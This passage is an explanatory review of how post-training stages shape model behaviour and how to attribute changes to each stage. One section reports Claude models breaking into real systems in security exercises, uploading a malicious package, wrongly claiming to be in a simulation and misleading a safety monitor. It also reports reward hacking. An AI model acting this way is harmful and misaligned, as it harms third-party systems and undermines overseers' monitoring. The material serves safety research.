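where $\pi_i$ is one policy and $\alpha_i$ is its share of the mixture. Suppose that RL can change only the shares. The researchers prove that the policies with the highest average reward on the training prompts then take over, and the shares of all the others shrink to zero. How the winning policy behaves on other prompts makes no difference, because those prompts never affect the reward.

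To show this, the researchers used SFT to teach a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions correctly when they carry the label A and refuses when they carry the label B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers then ran RL on questions with label A only, which raised accuracy on those from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero because RL had selected Alice, who refuses them, even though the model still had the knowledge to answer.

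The researchers planted this failure on purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures arise naturally. It does show that a good training score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations. If every safety prompt is a chat, a policy that behaves well only in chats earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere, so the reward doesn't steer training towards the second.

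### Incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that recent models can still fail badly outside the situations their developer tested. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

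In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt by the model to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

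Newer models did better but still took severely harmful actions. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real use because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour and the models correctly identified it as a simulation.

A model's stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it was misled by the model's claims about a simulation. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. Teams that use a judge model to test agents should therefore have it score the actions both with and without the agent's explanations.

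Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, so it doesn't attribute the problem to any single stage, such as SFT or preference training. It found milder examples in RL, such as a model deciding that a rule didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check it. These didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that RL wasn't consistently rewarding them. Anthropic suspects that attempts to break out of a restricted environment come from reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight of its production models never did.

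The clearest evidence about training comes from a few RL environments that Anthropic left out when training the released version of Mythos 5. These environments made a task impossible and rewarded the model for stopping. Anthropic trained one version with them and another without, and released the second partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later comparison, Anthropic started from a checkpoint partway through RL that scored 5.2 out of 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better. Further training with more of these environments reduced the score to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The released version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the missing environments may not account for the whole difference.

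## How to tell which stage caused a change

Anthropic could not attribute its models' biased reasoning to any one stage, even though it ran the training itself. Attribution is difficult in general because a stage combines an objective, a dataset, a number of training steps and a starting model, any of which could change a score. Scores could also differ because one checkpoint handles the format of the test questions better than another. Separating these causes takes extra training runs that each change one thing.

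### Five comparisons

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a checkpoint before and after each stage, and give them all the same tests | When the change happened in this pipeline | Whether the objective, the data or the extra training caused it |
| 2. Test the base model too, with prompts that suit it | Whether the model already had the ability or fault | Which part of the later training brought it out |
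| 3. Leave out one stage and keep the rest | What the stage adds to this pipeline | What it would add to a different pipeline |
| 4. Change the data and keep the objective and starting checkpoint | Whether the data matters under this objective | Which examples matter, if the datasets differ in several ways |
| 5. Change the objective and keep the data and starting checkpoint | Whether the objective matters at these settings | Which method is better in general |

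The first two steps need no extra training if the team already has the checkpoints. Comparing unrelated models is a poor substitute. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of human-like answers, even after adjusting for size and other features. But the tuned and untuned models also differed in ways that this adjustment can miss, and the base models' prompts ended with an extra "Answer:". The result is therefore an association across models, not a measurement of how tuning changed any one of them.

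Small differences in score can arise by chance. If a stage raises a score from 60% to 65% on a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 point to 9, treating the two results as independent. Comparing the checkpoints question by question usually narrows the interval, but the interval still doesn't include the variation between training runs. A team should therefore repeat at least the stages that need less compute with different random seeds.

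The score after one stage is also a poor guide to what will remain at the end of training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after SFT can be a misleading sign of how a model will perform after reinforcement learning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 learned during SFT and found that they generally persisted in later checkpoints, though some grew stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers could not predict.

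### Dividing the credit between two stages

Step 3 can give a stage two different values, depending on what else is in the pipeline. Suppose a team trains all four combinations of SFT and preference training and gets these scores:

| | Without SFT | With SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference training | 40 | 60 |
| With preference training | 55 | 65 |

If we count SFT first, it adds 20 points, raising the score from 40 to 60. If we count it after preference training, it adds only 10, from 55 to 65. Preference training adds 15 points if counted first and 5 if counted second. Because the gains overlap, the two stages together add 25 points, not the 35 we would get by summing their separate gains.

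Averaging over the two orders gives SFT 15 points and preference training 10, which add up to the full gain. This average is called the Shapley value. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to divide credit among language models that work together, and the same formula applies to training stages:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

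Here $N$ is the set of $n$ stages, $S$ is any group of stages that excludes stage $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained with the stages in $S$. The term in brackets is how much adding stage $i$ to that group changes the score. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the stages in which exactly the stages in $S$ come before $i$. With two stages, both fractions are one half, so SFT's credit is $\tfrac12(60-40) + \tfrac12(65-55) = 15$.

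The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among stages that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total gain, interchangeable stages get equal credit, a stage that never changes the score gets none, and a stage's credit for the sum of two scores is the sum of its credits for each. Calculating it requires a model for every combination of stages, so three stages need eight models and four need sixteen.

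The average is a fair way to share credit, but it isn't the right number for every decision. A team that already runs SFT and is deciding whether preference training is worth adding should use the 5 points that preference training adds after SFT, not the 10 points of average credit.

The order in which the team counts the stages can also differ from the order of training. The 65 in the example is the score of a model that went through SFT and then preference training, even if the team counts SFT second. A model trained in the reverse order might score 58, and the team would then be comparing two pipelines instead of dividing one total.

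The order of training stages matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers, controlling what share matched the majority view of each demographic group. The models usually exaggerated the imbalance, so a group with 70% of the training answers would get more than 70% of the model's agreement. The exaggeration was weakest when SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, and much stronger when GRPO came before DPO. One possible reason is that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly identical, which leaves a later GRPO stage little to learn from, since GRPO relies on differences in reward between samples.

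### When a team leaves out a stage

Results without SFT are often the hardest to get. Liu and colleagues always ran SFT first because the base models had to learn to answer with an option number. If a team skips SFT and the model can't produce a readable answer, the score for preference training alone mostly measures that failure.

It is easier to leave out the later stages. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The scores were very similar on ethical dilemmas, unsafe responses, refusals of harmless requests and cheating in a programming task. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, but did not extend this claim to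 other model families.

The later stages were therefore unnecessary for these scores, but they might still have a large effect after a weaker SFT stage. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Other models may differ too, since a few RL environments at Anthropic seem to have changed how Mythos 5 reasoned.

Showing that SFT caused a change isn't enough to identify which examples to remove. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team reports that filtering out SFT responses with an undesirable property often works surprisingly poorly.

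### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

A stage's apparent effect also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the reasoning (Think) and chat (Instruct) versions of Olmo 3 7B after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, excluding any written reasoning.

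Think reportedly lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RL. The reported losses for Instruct were 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RL. Most of Think's loss seems to have come from SFT, and most of Instruct's from SFT and DPO together.

But Instruct's SFT stage did not start from the base model. It started from Think's SFT checkpoint. These are the percentages of the base model's variety that remained at each point on the actual training path:

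| Line | Base | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100 | 38 | – | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 100 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

Instruct's own SFT stage raised variety by 24 points relative to the checkpoint it actually started from. The published 38% loss is correct relative to the base model, but it combines a large loss in one SFT run with a partial recovery in the next.

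Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns largely to the SFT data. Two models wrote all of Think's reasoning examples, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. Their explanation is plausible, but Instruct's SFT stage differed from Think's in both its data and its starting model. Running Instruct's SFT directly from the base model would separate the two effects.

DPO's effect has a similar problem. DPO removed only 4 points of variety in Think, compared with 23 in Instruct, possibly because Think had little left to lose. But Think also lost a smaller share of the variety it had before DPO, 11% compared with 37%, and the two lines used different preference pairs. Swapping the pairs between the two SFT checkpoints would show how much of the gap comes from the data.

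The researchers made the Think models skip their written reasoning, which required no training. Accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, but the answers did not regain their variety, so reasoning before each answer was not keeping them alike.

A third group of Olmo 3 models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to RL. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of their variety consisted of different wrong answers. How much the wrong answers matter depends on the task. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval.

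Each stage's share of an effect can change with model size, even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. At 7 billion parameters, SFT narrowed this spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. At 13 billion, SFT narrowed it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A team that tests its stages on a small model therefore can't assume that each stage will have the same share of the effect in a larger one.

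### Why preference training may leave values alone

When a stage has little effect, changing its data can show whether the method or the data is responsible. Bhatia and colleagues used this approach in *Value Drifts* to study models' stances on 11 contested topics. They asked checkpoints from throughout training 550 questions about these topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

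SFT set the models' stances early in training. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts followed the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

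The researchers then did preference training with PPO, DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model, on two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They concluded that this training causes little or no change in values. Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses in most pairs express similar values and differ mainly in style, tone or length, so comparing them gives the model almost no information about which stance to take.

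That conclusion is too strong for some of the paper's own results. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 shift that Alpaca produced on immigration, which is presented in the paper as a clear effect of SFT. DPO raised support by only 0.01, but raised opposition by 0.10.

Most of SimPO's shift came from a 0.24 drop in neutral answers. The researchers checked 500 neutral examples from WildChat, and 62% were refusals. If the model had learned its neutrality from similar data, SimPO may have taught it to answer questions it used to decline rather than to reverse its opinion.

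To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did differ in values. Another model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a value and once against it. The researchers trained with the supportive answers as the preferred ones, then swapped the labels and trained again from the same start. This table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat:

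| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |

DPO moved the stances a long way in both directions, so preference training can change values when the two responses in each pair express different ones. The comparison between methods is less reliable because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of its larger effect. The researchers chose each rate from earlier recommendations, which is a sensible way to get good models but a weak way to compare the objectives.

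The paper attributes PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. But PPO's effect also depended on the SFT data. It changed no stance by more than 0.14 when it started from the WildChat checkpoints, but it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when it started from an Alpaca checkpoint. The paper prints identical shifts on every topic for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one model's figures are probably a copying error. Even so, whether PPO preserves values seems to depend on the checkpoint it starts from.

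How easily a stance can be reversed also depends on the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version close to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. For some sequences that included GRPO, no data mixture restored balance.

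### Losing the ability to take the other side

All these tests measure the stance a model takes when nobody asks for a particular one. Training can also weaken steerability, the model's ability to adopt a different stance on request. For example, a recipe assistant might suggest meat by default, but it should switch to vegan recipes when a user says they are vegan.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. They trained each model towards one side, then tested it separately with neutral prompts and with an explicit instruction to follow one side or the other.

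During SFT, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their steerability, or ability to follow the opposing side, started high and declined as training went on. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. Both effects spread to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words, although steerability lasted longer in those answers.

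A model could fail to answer from a requested view because it refuses, or because it no longer recognises which answer fits that view. To find out which, the researchers described one side and asked the model which answer expressed it. The model got this wrong on most of the questions where steering failed. Further training only on recognition questions restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the default stance unchanged.

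Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided data, so released models may lose much less. They also ran DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1, with no common scale for the strength of training, so the results don't rank the methods. A team checking its own stages should run every test of values at least twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a request for the opposite view, because the neutral prompt alone can't distinguish a new default from a lost ability.

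### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than SFT?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to compare objectives in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used two tasks to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. In the first, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through a city. It used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

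These are the success rates under the changed rules, as percentages. For navigation, they count individual steps:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Every score rose with RL and fell with more SFT, but in every row the drop from SFT was larger than the gain from RL. RL started from a model that had already been through SFT, which the researchers found necessary to stabilize its output format. The experiment therefore compares more SFT with a switch to RL, and doesn't show that a team could skip SFT.

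Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training prompts caused SFT's failure. They reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Every training prompt stated the same rules, so the model could do well in training without reading them.

In a control test, the prompt gave new rules, such as using numbers for the four directions, but the program marked answers by the old rules. The SFT models did about as well as they had on the original task, with one exception on the card game. They could still solve the puzzles, but they weren't following the new instructions.

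The researchers then varied the rules during training. In Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four directions with random words in each example and explained the new names in the prompt. Performance on unfamiliar rules rose markedly, and the score in the control fell sharply because the model now followed the prompt. This strongly supports their explanation. However, the varied training also makes the test easier, because a new set of names is more like the examples the model was trained on.

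Training on varied prompts did not teach the models to solve harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with more boxes. For those, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written-out reasoning, and the models trained with both matched or beat their RL models. The SFT loss was enough to pass on the skill, but RL had helped to create the data, because the demonstrations came from a model trained with RL on the same tasks.

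The length of training can also change whether a stage appears to generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it followed instructions worse than the base model. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science questions in GPQA, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Scores on several tests fell before they rose, so a team that saved only an early checkpoint would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

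The gains depended on good solutions and a capable base model. The tuned models also helped with harmful requests more often, and this increase was much larger when the solutions included the long reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on more data than SFT, because it uses several sampled answers to each question while SFT uses one. In their first comparison, RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per question did less well. When they gave SFT as many answers as RL had sampled, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well as RL. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model.

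Here too, RL produced most of the best SFT data. The general scores also seem to depend partly on answer format. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered this to 1.1%, probably because the marking program couldn't read most of the answers. RL raised it to 45.7%. Part of RL's early lead may therefore come from producing answers that the program can read.

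These experiments support the claim that SFT often generalises worse than RL when it uses few examples, fixed prompts and short answers. They don't support a general rule that SFT memorises, because better data can close the gap, although producing that data may still require RL.

All four studies used a program or an answer key to determine which answers were correct. None used a reward model trained on human preferences, which can overrate long or flattering answers, so they can't settle whether RLHF generalises better than SFT on open-ended requests. Kirk and colleagues' comparison, in which RLHF held up better on requests with linked steps, is more relevant to that question.

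A team can test directly what caused a change by adding two runs to a fair comparison of DPO and PPO. One continues SFT on the preferred responses, and the other uses rejection sampling with as many samples as the PPO run draws. All four runs start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same preference data. If rejection sampling does as well as PPO on new kinds of request, the gain comes from selecting responses, and the team can use rejection sampling, which is simpler.
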